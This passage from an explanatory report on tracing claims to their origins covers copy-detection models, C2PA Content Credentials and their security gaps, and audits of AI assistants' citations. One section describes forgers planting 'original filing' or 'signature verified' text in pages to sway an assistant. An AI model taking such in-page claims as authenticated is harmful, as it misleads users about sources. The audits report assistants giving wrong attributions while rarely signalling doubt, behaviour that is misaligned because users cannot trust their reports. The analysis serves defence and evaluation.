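The model puts numbers on how much more a shared mistake reveals than a shared correct value. Let ε be the probability that a site working alone gets a value wrong, *n* the number of equally likely wrong values, and *c* the share of a copier's values that it copied. Two independent sites give the same true value with probability (1 − ε)² and the same false value with probability ε²/*n*. If one copies from the other, the probability of the same false value rises to ε*c* + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*. With ε at 0.2, *n* at 10 and *c* at 0.8, the probabilities are:

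| The two sites have | If independent | If one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same true value | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| the same false value | 0.004 | 0.16 | 40 |
| different values | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

Sites 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones, so their combined ratio is about 94,000 to 1 in favour of copying. Sites 1 and 2 share three true values and disagree on two, which gives a ratio of 0.07, or about 14 to 1 against copying.

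Counting shared mistakes requires knowing the right answers, but finding the right answers requires knowing which sites to trust. Dong and colleagues' program therefore alternates between estimating who copied and estimating which values are true. It first estimates the probability of copying without knowing the true values, and puts it at 0.87 for Sites 1 and 2. It then gives suspected copiers less weight, takes a vote on each value, and recalculates. Sites 1 and 2 share only values that won the vote, so the probability that one copied the other falls to 0.18. Sites 3, 4 and 5 remain strongly suspected of copying. This method gets four of the five researchers right. When the program also gives more weight to sites that have been accurate elsewhere, it gets Carey right as well.

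Copiers keep part of their vote, because a site that copies most of its data may still check some of it. If *c* is 0.8 and any two of three agreeing sites have a 0.4 probability of being linked, their three votes count as about 2.1. This is a rough version of the odds calculation's allowance for partly checked copies.

The basic formula detects copying but not its direction. To find the direction, the researchers compare the accuracy of the shared data with the accuracy of each source's other data. Suppose a finance website and a regulator's database share 60 figures, nearly all correct. The regulator's other figures are just as accurate, but a third of the website's other figures are wrong. The shared figures match the regulator's usual accuracy, so the website is probably the copier. This comparison doesn't help if the two sources are equally accurate. For example, Sites 3 and 4 have identical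 data, and the final calculation gives each direction a probability of 0.49, although Site 3 was the source.

The method works best on catalogues and databases, where two sources overlap on many facts. Two news articles about Marlbeck may share only one mistake. One version of the model gives less weight to common errors, such as listing a researcher's previous employer.

### Original reporting in search results and social feeds

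An assistant usually starts from a search engine's results, so it helps if the search engine ranks the original first. Google announced in September 2019 that it was trying to do this for news, with the ranking change and new rater instructions described earlier. Google uses scores from its more than 10,000 raters to judge whether a change to its software is an improvement, not to move the pages they rate. Raters also consider whether a publisher has a record of original reporting, such as a Pulitzer Prize. According to Axios' *New Google rules aim to boost original reporting in search results* (2019), Google asks them to look into who wrote an article and where it came from. Google did not explain how its software recognises an original report.

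Axios' *Google adds "highly cited" label to search results* (2022) describes a later feature with a known basis, a label for items that other news outlets frequently cite. Press releases, announcements and news stories can all receive the label, so it could lead a reader to a primary source.

Google's efforts seem to be continuing. Its current guide to its ranking systems lists "original content systems", which are meant to show original reporting ahead of pages that cite it. When several pages are very similar, a separate system shows only the most relevant, which may not be the original. In February 2026, Google updated Discover, its feed of recommended articles, and said that it would show more original and in-depth work from sites with expertise in a subject (Google, 2026). None of these documents gives a figure for how often the original ranks first. When a website owner asked why Google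 treated a copy of an article republished on LinkedIn as the original, the company acknowledged that a republished copy may rank above the owner's own site, Search Engine Roundtable reported.

Facebook was more specific about its method. In *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook*, Brown and Levin (2020) explained that the company would group articles on the same story and find the ones that others most often cited as the original source. If several of these articles were available for a person's feed, Facebook would boost the more original one. It started with news in English. In January 2021 it also began to show people fewer articles with no new reporting or analysis. New interviews, exclusive documents and original photographs counted as original reporting, and so did "significant analysis", a looser standard than gathering the facts.

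Facebook has since dropped at least part of this. In July 2025 it removed "Unoriginal News Articles" from its published list of content it demotes, along with a guideline on websites with little original content, according to the *Content Distribution Guidelines* of its owner, Meta. Meta gave no reason and did not mention the boost for original reports.

In the same month, Facebook announced in *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) that it would reduce the reach of duplicate videos and of accounts that repeatedly repost other people's work. It was also testing a link from each duplicate to the original video, a simple form of tracing. Tubefilter (2026) quotes Facebook as saying that views of original short videos roughly doubled in the second half of 2025.

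These rules cover who made a video, not where its information came from. According to MediaPost's *Meta Defines 'Original' Content, Tests Protection Tools*, a post can qualify as original if the publisher filmed or created it, so a video of someone reading out another newspaper's investigation would apparently count.

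## Field record: signed provenance data and Content Credentials

Text analysis has to infer who copied whom. Publishers could remove some of the guesswork by attaching a signed history to each file they release. The main system for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies founded in 2021. Its backers include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. The coalition calls these histories *Content Credentials*. The standard is voluntary and covers photographs, video, audio and documents.

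### What a credential contains

A credential begins with *assertions*, which are statements about the file. They might record that a camera took a picture, when, and what an editor changed afterwards. Every standard credential must record whether someone created the file from scratch or opened an existing one. If an AI model generated the content, a separate field records that.

One assertion holds a hash of the content, made with a stronger kind of hash function than MinHash needs. C2PA recommends SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so the hash ties the credential to one exact picture.

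The signing software then gathers the assertions into a record that C2PA calls a *claim*, a narrower use of the word than in "a claim about Marlbeck's losses". C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an earlier edition of the specification, explains that the software signs this record on behalf of the signer. The software uses a *private key*, a secret number stored in the camera or program. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can create it. The record includes a hash of each assertion. If a forger edits an assertion, its hash no longer matches the record, and if the forger edits the record to match, the signature fails.

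A public key is only a number, so a *certificate* identifies the key's owner. *Validators*, the programs that check credentials, look for the signer on a *trust list*. Forgers can make their own certificates, but a validator should report the signer as unrecognised.

The signer is usually a device or a program. According to slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), the tool signs information it can observe, such as the time of capture and the edits. A person or organisation can separately vouch for the context, such as who appears in a picture. Another body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), provides for this in its *Identity Assertion*, under which the named person or organisation adds a second signature covering particular assertions.

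The feature most useful for tracing is the list of *ingredients*, the files used to make the current one. When someone crops a photo, the original is the parent of the cropped version. Clips in a video are components, and a picture given to an AI model is an input. Each ingredient can have its own credential, so the record can branch back to every starting file. It is like a family tree of manuscripts in which each copyist recorded the parent, so no editor has to work it out later.

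### One photograph, from camera to assistant

Suppose an agency photographer takes a picture of people queuing outside a Marlbeck branch on the morning after the filing. The camera records that it captured the image and when. It computes the hash, signs the record and stores the credential inside the image file.

At the agency, an editor opens the picture. The editing program checks the camera's credential, notes that it was valid, and lists the original as the parent. The editor then crops out a parked van and brightens the rest. These edits change the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches, and the program writes a new credential with the two edits and a new hash, signed with its own key. C2PA's guidance for implementers describes a newspaper doing nearly the same thing with a crop and a vignette.

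A newspaper's website shrinks the picture to fit the page, which changes the pixels again. If the publishing software supports C2PA, it adds a third credential. If it doesn't, it may delete the history or leave a credential that no longer matches the picture.

An assistant that finds the page can't check the credential by looking at the picture, because the credential is in the file's metadata and checking it takes exact arithmetic. Separate software has to download the file, recompute the hash, verify the signature and look up the signer. It can then give the model the picture's history: a particular kind of camera took it at 8:40 that morning, the agency's program cropped and brightened it, and the newspaper's system resized it.

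Part of this history is second-hand, because the assistant has the cropped picture but not the original and so can't recompute the original's hash. It has to rely on the editing program's note that the camera's credential was valid. C2PA's explainer acknowledges this limit. It also acknowledges that the record won't mention a crop made in a program that ignores the standard, although whoever signs the file next implicitly vouches for the crop.

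### What a valid credential proves

If every check succeeds, the assistant can identify which device or program signed the file and confirm that nobody has changed the signed content since. The checks don't show whether the people in the photo were queuing to withdraw money or waiting for a bus. If the signed record includes the caption "Savers rush to withdraw their money", the signature shows that nobody altered it after signing, but the photographer could still have been mistaken.

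C2PA says that a credential doesn't show whether the content is true. For example, a camera would correctly sign a photograph of a printed fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), says that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes the guarantee more narrowly, saying that the metadata is unmodified and can be attributed to a specific key.

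The key may also be poorly protected. Young and colleagues think an ordinary offline camera can't give high confidence, because an attacker may control the device that does the signing. They want manufacturers to put the signing in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can record how secure the signing device is.

Even the guarantee that nothing has changed has gaps. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, carried out an independent security analysis of versions 2.2 to 2.4 and of the tools that check credentials. They give four examples:

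| File | Result |
|---|---|
| Signed image with a trusted timestamp | The researchers replaced the timestamp, and validators displayed the new date without a warning |
| Photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro | The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one |
| AI image signed by a Nikon Z6 III camera | Months after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, an Adobe tool reported a valid signature. Another tool reported an invalid one, and neither mentioned the revocation |
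| Image from an Arizona government pilot | It passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed |

Some of these failures follow from choices in the standard. The signature doesn't cover the timestamp. The phone puts the location in an *exclusion range*, a part of the file that the hash skips so that people can remove private details later. Validators don't have to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, because the designers worried that the check would reveal what people were looking at.

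The Arizona case matters most for tracing because tracing often leads to old files. The certificates on those files may have expired, so an assistant that treated every failed check as a sign of forgery would reject genuine records.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They acknowledge that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Their examples don't show that forgery is common, but they do show that it is possible, which is a good reason to treat a valid credential as strong evidence rather than proof. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from the Princeton research centre CITP, similarly advises newsrooms not to use such tools as definitive classifiers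 of real and fake.

### How far the standard covers text

Most claims travel as text, and here the standard is much newer. In January 2026 Young and colleagues wrote that C2PA could cover text only in files with room for metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. That was already enough for a regulator to sign Marlbeck's filing. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, added plain text. (C2PA's own guidance for implementers still lists text as a format that can't hold a credential.)

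Version 2.4 has three ways to attach a credential to text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a free software library's page on PyPI. Structured files can hold the credential in a comment block, and web pages can hold it in an HTML tag. For plain text, the software encodes it as a string of invisible characters, which survive copying and pasting.

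Provenance data can survive a paste and still become invalid. If a newspaper cuts the last two paragraphs of the agency's story, the text no longer matches its hash. The newspaper's publishing system could sign the shorter version and list the agency's story as an ingredient, and the agency could list the filing as an ingredient of its own story. If the agency and all forty newspapers did this, an assistant could trace any of the newspapers' stories to the filing through these links, without comparing wording.

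The writer at the finance website would still break the chain of provenance. Someone who reads a story and retypes its facts has not used the agency's file, so the software has no ingredient to record. The website could sign the rewrite, and the credential would be valid even with "$14 million" in it. C2PA can record a file's history, but not the steps where a person reads a claim and restates it.

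### Who uses it

Camera makers and software companies have gone furthest in adopting Content Credentials. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, reports that by early 2026 Nikon, Sony and Leica had begun to embed credentials when a photo is taken, and Adobe had added them to Photoshop, Lightroom and its image generator Firefly. Lynch and Hanna (2025), of Google, report that the company's Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to every photo taken with the built-in camera app. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened a service that lets individual photographers share proof that they took a picture.

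News organisations are mostly at an earlier stage. Quinn (2025), in a presentation for the news technology body IPTC, lists France Télévisions as an adopter and describes a BBC trial with a pre-release Sony video camera. The French agency AFP tested the standard during the 2024 American election. AFP is now adding the standard to its video delivery with the software company Dalet and expects to finish a trial version in early 2027, according to 久遠 (2026), in *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*. Web publishing tools are also adding support, but in November 2026 the credential checker for Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, was still an early test version with gaps in how it determines which sources to trust (TheDropTimes, 2026, *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps*).

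YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label in October 2024. According to C2PA (2026), TikTok attaches credentials to realistic AI content that people make with its tools, and joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. By the coalition's own count, more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard, but that figure doesn't show what share of the pictures on the web carry a credential.

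Companies can also submit products to C2PA's conformance programme, which began in late 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, says in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that the programme ensures that tools behave consistently. But Golaszewski and colleagues found conforming validators that contradicted each other, and say that certification relies largely on companies' reports about their own products.

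### What happens to credentials online

A credential helps an assistant only if it is still attached when the assistant finds the file. C2PA's guidance says social media platforms commonly remove metadata when they resize or compress images, but it doesn't say how often. It also notes that many publishers, including the *New York Times*, remove metadata from images on their own sites.

In a small test in October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded one AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The test mainly measured what viewers were told, so a platform that showed nothing could have either deleted the credential or ignored it. The difference matters to an assistant because its software could still read a credential that the platform keeps but doesn't display.

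C2PA lets publishers link a picture to its credential even after the credential has been stripped from the file. The publisher stores a copy of the credential in an online repository, then either hides an identifying watermark in the picture or computes a *fingerprint*, a code that stays similar when someone resizes the picture. Anyone who finds the picture without its credential can use the watermark or fingerprint to look up the stored copy. Fingerprints match only approximately, so C2PA recommends that a person compare the two pictures before accepting a match.

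The same lookup can expose a replaced credential. In one of C2PA's examples, a man takes an old video of civil unrest, removes its credential, adds his own valid signature and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches a repository, finds the original record with an earlier date and rejects the video. This check works only if the person who filmed the video stored a copy of the record, and it is less reliable because timestamps can be replaced.

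European law now requires some marking, though for a different purpose. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026. According to the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, it requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

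These duties concern whether an AI system produced something, not where its information came from. A marked AI rewrite of the Marlbeck story doesn't have to mention the filing, and a human rewrite doesn't need a mark. An AFP executive has called for watermarks on all content, whether or not AI made it. Those would be more useful for tracing.

Assistants have made less progress than cameras. Google said in November 2025 that its Gemini app, which could already check pictures for the company's own watermark, would later also read Content Credentials. That kind of check works on pictures the user uploads. It is much less clear whether any assistant verifies the credentials of pictures and articles it retrieves in a search, and this could easily differ between an assistant's app and its API.

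### The privacy objection

A provenance record that helps an assistant trace a video to its source can also help a government identify the person who filmed it. In July 2026, the human rights group WITNESS published a report on this danger, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, built around seven scenarios. Masnick (2026) quotes one of them at length in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*.

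A documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organise, then tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

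Other risks remain even if nobody's name is in the file. Someone could collect the times, places and device details from months of an activist's photographs and work out where the activist goes. A government could require journalists to register before their work can carry credentials, and WITNESS says this would need no change to the standard. People who only check a file may also leave a record of what they looked at.

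C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* addresses part of this. It states that the system is voluntary, that no workflow requires sensitive information, and that since version 2.0 the assertions C2PA controls can't include explicit personal details. But the software maker's default setting caused the leak, and the filmmaker's name gets into the file through CAWG's identity extension. That extension is outside the core standard, so C2PA's rule about its own assertions would not have prevented the leak.

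In Google's reply, Lynch and Hanna say that the Pixel 10 handles certificates so that nobody can link pictures to one another or to the person who took them. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that this kind of protection stops viewers from connecting two pictures, but the body that issued the certificates can still recognise them. Paquin suggests newer forms of cryptography that would let a camera prove it holds a genuine certificate without revealing which one.

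WITNESS still supports the technology. Its *Trustworthy by Design* describes the report's launch, where WITNESS representative Jacobo Castellanos called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for safeguards against surveillance. That seems right, and the filmmaker's case suggests an obvious safeguard, which is to leave names out unless the user chooses to add them.

However, the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, warns that readers and platforms may trust work without credentials less, as the reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) describes in *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*. Small outlets and independent journalists could suffer most, because they may struggle to get onto the trust lists. C2PA says it doesn't intend to create two tiers of media, but the answer in its explainer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe".

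An assistant can be more precise than "maybe" by working out the odds. Suppose 2% of genuine news pictures on the web still have a valid credential, and 0.5% of misleading ones do. A valid credential then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the picture being genuine. A missing one has a ratio of 0.98/0.995, or about 0.98, which is almost no evidence against the picture. An assistant that marked down every unsigned picture would penalise the anonymous filmmaker for a precaution that most honest publishers never had to consider. If signing became common, the ratio for a missing credential would fall, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous would face more pressure.

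### When a page says it is the original

Signatures matter partly because a model can't reliably recognise an original by reading it. Kawada and Kellis (2026) explain why in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, where they separate three meanings of provenance. *Claimed provenance* is a text's own description of its origin, such as the heading "Original filing, as submitted to the regulator". *Role-based provenance* is the text's place in the conversation, such as whether it came from the user or a search tool. *Authenticated provenance* is an origin that something outside the text has established.

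If a genuine source and an outsider could both have written the same text, a model given only the text can't determine with certainty which of them wrote it.

The text becomes weaker evidence that a page is genuine as more outsiders imitate it. Suppose an assistant sees equal numbers of genuine filings and other pages, and every genuine filing has the heading. If 2% of the other pages also have it, the heading has a likelihood ratio of 50, and an assistant that always believes it will misjudge 1% of all the pages. If all the other pages have it, the ratio falls to 1, and an assistant relying on the heading can do no better than a coin toss.

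In general, if the two origins are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

(1 − *d*) / 2

where *d* is the *total variation distance* between the texts that the two origins produce. It is 1 if they never produce the same text and 0 if they produce the same texts equally often. In the example, *d* falls from 0.98 to 0. A more intelligent model can't get below this limit, because the information it needs isn't in the text.

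Training an assistant to give extra weight to documents labelled as originals makes forgery more rewarding, because anyone who can write the label gets the extra weight. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly models react to such labels. The text's role in the conversation doesn't show whether it is authentic either, because a search tool delivers a regulator's page and a forger's page through the same channel.

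A tag that software verifies with a secret key can show whether a message is genuine. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a *message authentication code*, a short code computed from a message and a key that the outsider doesn't have. If the code is 128 bits long, a random guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. Genuine and forged messages almost never look the same to the checker, so *d* is close to 1 and the error rate is close to 0. C2PA's signatures can do a similar job for files on the open web, where a publisher can't share a secret key with every reader.

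The signature check has to happen outside the text that the model reads, because a forger can type "signature verified" as easily as "original filing". Developers therefore need to put the result somewhere a web page can't write to, and make sure the model doesn't mistake a sentence on the page for the result.

For many documents, an assistant can rely on something simpler than C2PA: the certificate check its software makes when it opens a secure web page. Because of that check, a filing fetched from the regulator's own address almost certainly came from the regulator's site. This is also authenticated provenance, as long as the model gets the address from the software rather than from the page. It can fail if someone hacks the site or if the site lets the public upload documents.

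If a user pastes in a document and says "this is the original", the assistant has only the user's word for where it came from. It can check this by fetching the filing from the regulator and comparing the two, or by verifying the file's signature if it has one. If it can do neither, it can still answer from the document, but it should write "the copy you gave me states $14 million" and not "Marlbeck told its regulator".

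## Observation: which sources deployed assistants cite

An assistant can check a page's signature or web address only after it has found the page. To learn which pages deployed assistants find and cite, researchers ask them questions and record the links in their answers. Most of these audits check whether the cited page supports the answer or whether the site has a good reputation, and a few check whether the link leads to the original source.

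### Early tests with known articles

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, published two early tests in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. In the first, *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT to identify the sources of 200 quotations from articles by 20 publishers. They chose quotations for which Google or Bing returned the original article in the top three results. ChatGPT got some or all of the answer wrong 153 times, and indicated any difficulty only seven times. Forty of the quotations came from publishers that blocked ChatGPT's search crawler, so at least 113 of the wrong answers concerned publishers that did not block it.

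Some of the links led to copies. The *New York Times* blocked OpenAI's crawlers, and when the researchers quoted its article about an endangered whale species, ChatGPT linked to DMS Retail, a website that had plagiarised the whole piece. *MIT Technology Review* allowed the crawler, yet ChatGPT credited one of its articles to Government Technology, a site that had syndicated it. OpenAI replied that the test was atypical and that the Tow Center had withheld its data. An assistant that traces a claim has to do something very similar to the test, although few people paste in a paragraph and ask who wrote it.

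The second test, in February 2025, covered eight search tools and 1,600 queries. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Across its 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, but its paid version cited syndicated copies of the newspaper's articles for three of the ten quotations.

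Newer products have since replaced all of these, so the error rates are out of date. The researchers also ran each query only once, and ChatGPT often gave a different answer when they repeated a question. The design is still useful because each query has a known right answer, the page where the article first appeared. But it tests whether an assistant can find the origin of the article, not the origin of the claims in it. An assistant that matched a paragraph about Marlbeck to the agency's story would get full marks without reaching the filing.

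### Audits of news answers

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a much larger study with more ordinary questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the others in fewer than 25%.

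"Sourcing" here covered missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, such as crediting the BBC with something it never reported. An answer that accurately cited a newspaper's rewrite of a BBC investigation could pass, so the 31% is not an estimate of how often assistants fail to cite the original source.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran a test more relevant to copying. It asked ten chatbots about false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly on subjects that few other outlets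 had covered. They concluded that the chatbots used these sites because better sources were lacking.

Both teams measured whether chatbots repeated falsehoods, not whether they found where the falsehoods originated. But Alyukov and colleagues' explanation matters for tracing, because copies of one claim may fill the search results on a subject that nobody else has covered.

### Good sites and original sources

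In 2026 two research groups measured the quality of cited sources on a larger scale. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 100 questions to 12 systems: eight language models, Google Search and three search tools built for AI. The questions ranged from shopping advice to fact-checking. A language model graded the 3,996 cited pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy, neutrality, author standing and amount of advertising.

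GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 89.1 out of 100. The other eleven systems, including Google, scored between 78.3 and 83.4. GPT-5 scored higher because the pages it cited came from better-known organisations and authors, and made claims that were easier to verify. Google's top five results scored slightly higher on relevance.

The accuracy score comes closest to measuring origin. A page earns a 5 if it supports its claims with primary sources such as government or scientific documents, and a 4 if it relies on news reports. So *SourceBench* rewards pages that point to primary sources, but it doesn't check whether the assistant could have cited those sources directly. Marlbeck's filing would probably lose marks for having no named author and a cluttered layout, so a newspaper's signed article about the filing could easily score higher.

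The ranking also calls for caution. Two graduate students graded only 45 pages to calibrate the model, and its marks differed from theirs by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the quality being graded. Averaging over hundreds of pages removes random error, but it would not remove any consistent preference the model has for famous names. The corresponding author also works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

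In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States. Google returned a summary for 13.7% of all queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The 7,583 summaries contained 61,212 links.

The researchers gave each site a credibility score between 0 and 1, based on ratings by experts and the public. Whether the summaries' sources beat ordinary search results depends on how far down the page the comparison goes:

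| Search links included | Mean score of the summary's sources | Mean score of the search links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

About half of all first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the links in the summaries. This gap explains much of the difference in the last row. Someone who usually clicks one of the top few results would find sources at least as credible as those in the summary.

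Xu and colleagues also split the summaries into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each with the pages cited. They classed 11.0% as unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One unsupported claim was that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to the source, the spacecraft would only loop around it. The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers did not read the social media pages. If those pages supported every apparently unsupported claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some other apparent errors were weather forecasts that had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the page.

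Better sources did not make the summaries noticeably more faithful, so better source selection will not remove the need to check the answer.

Neither measure identifies where a claim originated. The credibility score applies to a whole site, so a newspaper's own investigation and an agency story it reprinted get the same score. Scores are also missing for 40% of the cited links, including those to nfl.com, the National Football League's site. Half of the queries were about sport, and nfl.com is the primary source for the league's fixtures and results, so the credibility comparison left out some of the most obvious original sources.

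### ChatGPT's reported move towards primary sources

In the second half of 2026, several companies that track citations reported that ChatGPT had begun to cite a different mix of sites. In October, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported on American rankings from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. Government health sites, research sites and regulators had climbed, while sites that explain things to general readers had fallen.

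Rankings of the sites that assistants cite are weak evidence that assistants are citing original sources more often. A government health site contains datasets and official decisions, but also many leaflets that explain other people's research. A research site may hold both a trial and a review of trials. If ChatGPT switched from citing a commercial article about flu to citing a government leaflet about flu, its source would be more official but no closer to the original studies.

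Rankings also change a good deal from month to month. Ong (2026), *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, is an Ahrefs list that an AI agent updates. Nine of its fifty sites were new that month. Citations to one site had risen by 62% since October, and those to another had fallen by 46%. Wikipedia, which is not a primary source for most of what it contains, was still first, with 10.1% of the citations to the listed sites.

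The most striking change was in citations of Reddit, the discussion forum. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* gives figures from Promptwatch, another tracking company. Reddit received 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations between 18 July and 7 August, but an average of 0.52% from 14 August. Over the same period, its citations fell by 31% in Google's AI Mode and 11% in AI Overviews.

Fewer Reddit citations do not necessarily mean more citations of primary sources. If the lost citations were spread proportionally over all other sites, each site's share would rise by only about 3%, for example from 2.00% to 2.07%. A forum post can also be a primary source. When a customer describes how Marlbeck treated them, the post is a first-hand account, and an article about "angry customers on Reddit" is the secondary source.

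A similar drop happened in 2025. Semrush, which also sells tracking tools, followed 230,000 prompts over 13 weeks that year and found that ChatGPT's citations of Reddit and Wikipedia fell sharply in mid-September, though the two remained its most-cited sites. The fall in August 2026 could therefore be part of a lasting change or another swing.

Chen and Koudas's academic data offer some evidence that ChatGPT tends to cite sources close to the subject. In their questions about home internet service, asked daily from late June to late September 2026, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to internet providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. When a Reddit thread and another page ranked equally in ChatGPT's search, the thread's odds of being cited were 0.3 times the other page's. The questions covered both prices, for which a provider's site is the right source, and reliability, for which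 it is a poor one.

They also measured how much citations drift without any announced change, by comparing how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website in separate fortnights. Fortnights two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation in citation frequency between pages, and those ten weeks apart shared 14%.

Measurements like theirs have a further problem because they use the API, the service through which programmers send questions to a model. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that the API's citations matched ChatGPT's more often by site than by exact page. That may be good enough for ranking sites, but the exact page matters for tracing, because Marlbeck's filing and the regulator's press release about it could be on the same site.

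The change may be hurting news publishers. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported in November that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. But a month earlier, *'AI is now a decision layer for customers'* (Constantin, 2026) described a Semrush index in which ChatGPT cited news more than Gemini or Google's AI search tools did. Both can be right, because "up to 90%" is the largest loss for any one publisher, and ChatGPT could cite fewer news articles than before but still more than its rivals.

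Nobody outside OpenAI has established the cause. Promptwatch's co-founder said the obvious explanation for the Reddit figures was a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but could not rule out a fault in Promptwatch's own data collection. OpenAI was already describing ChatGPT search in 2024 as a way to reach "original, high-quality content from the web", so that aim can't explain why citations changed two years later. In its 2025 reply to the Tow Center, OpenAI mentioned clear links and attribution and promised to keep improving the results, but neither statement committed it to putting primary sources first.

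The companies behind most of these figures sell advice or software to businesses that want assistants to mention them, and sudden changes help those sales. The figures may still be accurate, but each company chooses its own questions, and a set with many health questions will produce more citations of government health sites than a set about laptops. Citation counts also leave out answers without citations. According to Southern's October report, most of ChatGPT's answers to people who used the free version without logging in involved no search.

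### The council website or the local newspaper

A British study from October 2026 found a strong preference for official sources. Searchable, which sells AI-visibility tracking to businesses, asked five AI products 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities. The questions covered crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport and local events. The study used 30,000 prompts in total, so each question probably went to each product three times. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) reports that ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers about crime.

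According to another figure in the same article, local newspapers made up 21.2% of ChatGPT's citations and national ones 18.8%. The two local figures must measure different things, and the larger one may be a share of news citations only. Either way, local titles did badly. Only one, Wales Online, was among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources, and it ranked 18th.

For many of these questions, the official site is the right source. If a resident asks whether the council approved a planning application, the decision notice is the original source, and a newspaper can only repeat it. The notice also contains conditions that a short article might leave out. A newspaper that rewrites a council press release adds only new chances for error, and the earlier British research on press releases and agency copy suggests that such rewriting is common. *Is local news actually hollowing out?* (Kunova,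 2026) describes a six-year study which found that original local reporting was being squeezed out at Reach, Britain's largest local newspaper group. To the extent that this is true, an assistant that skips local news misses less than it once would have.

The difficulty comes when the official body has a stake in the claim, as Marlbeck did when it claimed to have given borrowers fair warning. Suppose a council closes a care home and says on its website that it consulted residents fairly, but a local reporter finds that officials left 200 objections out of their summary for councillors.

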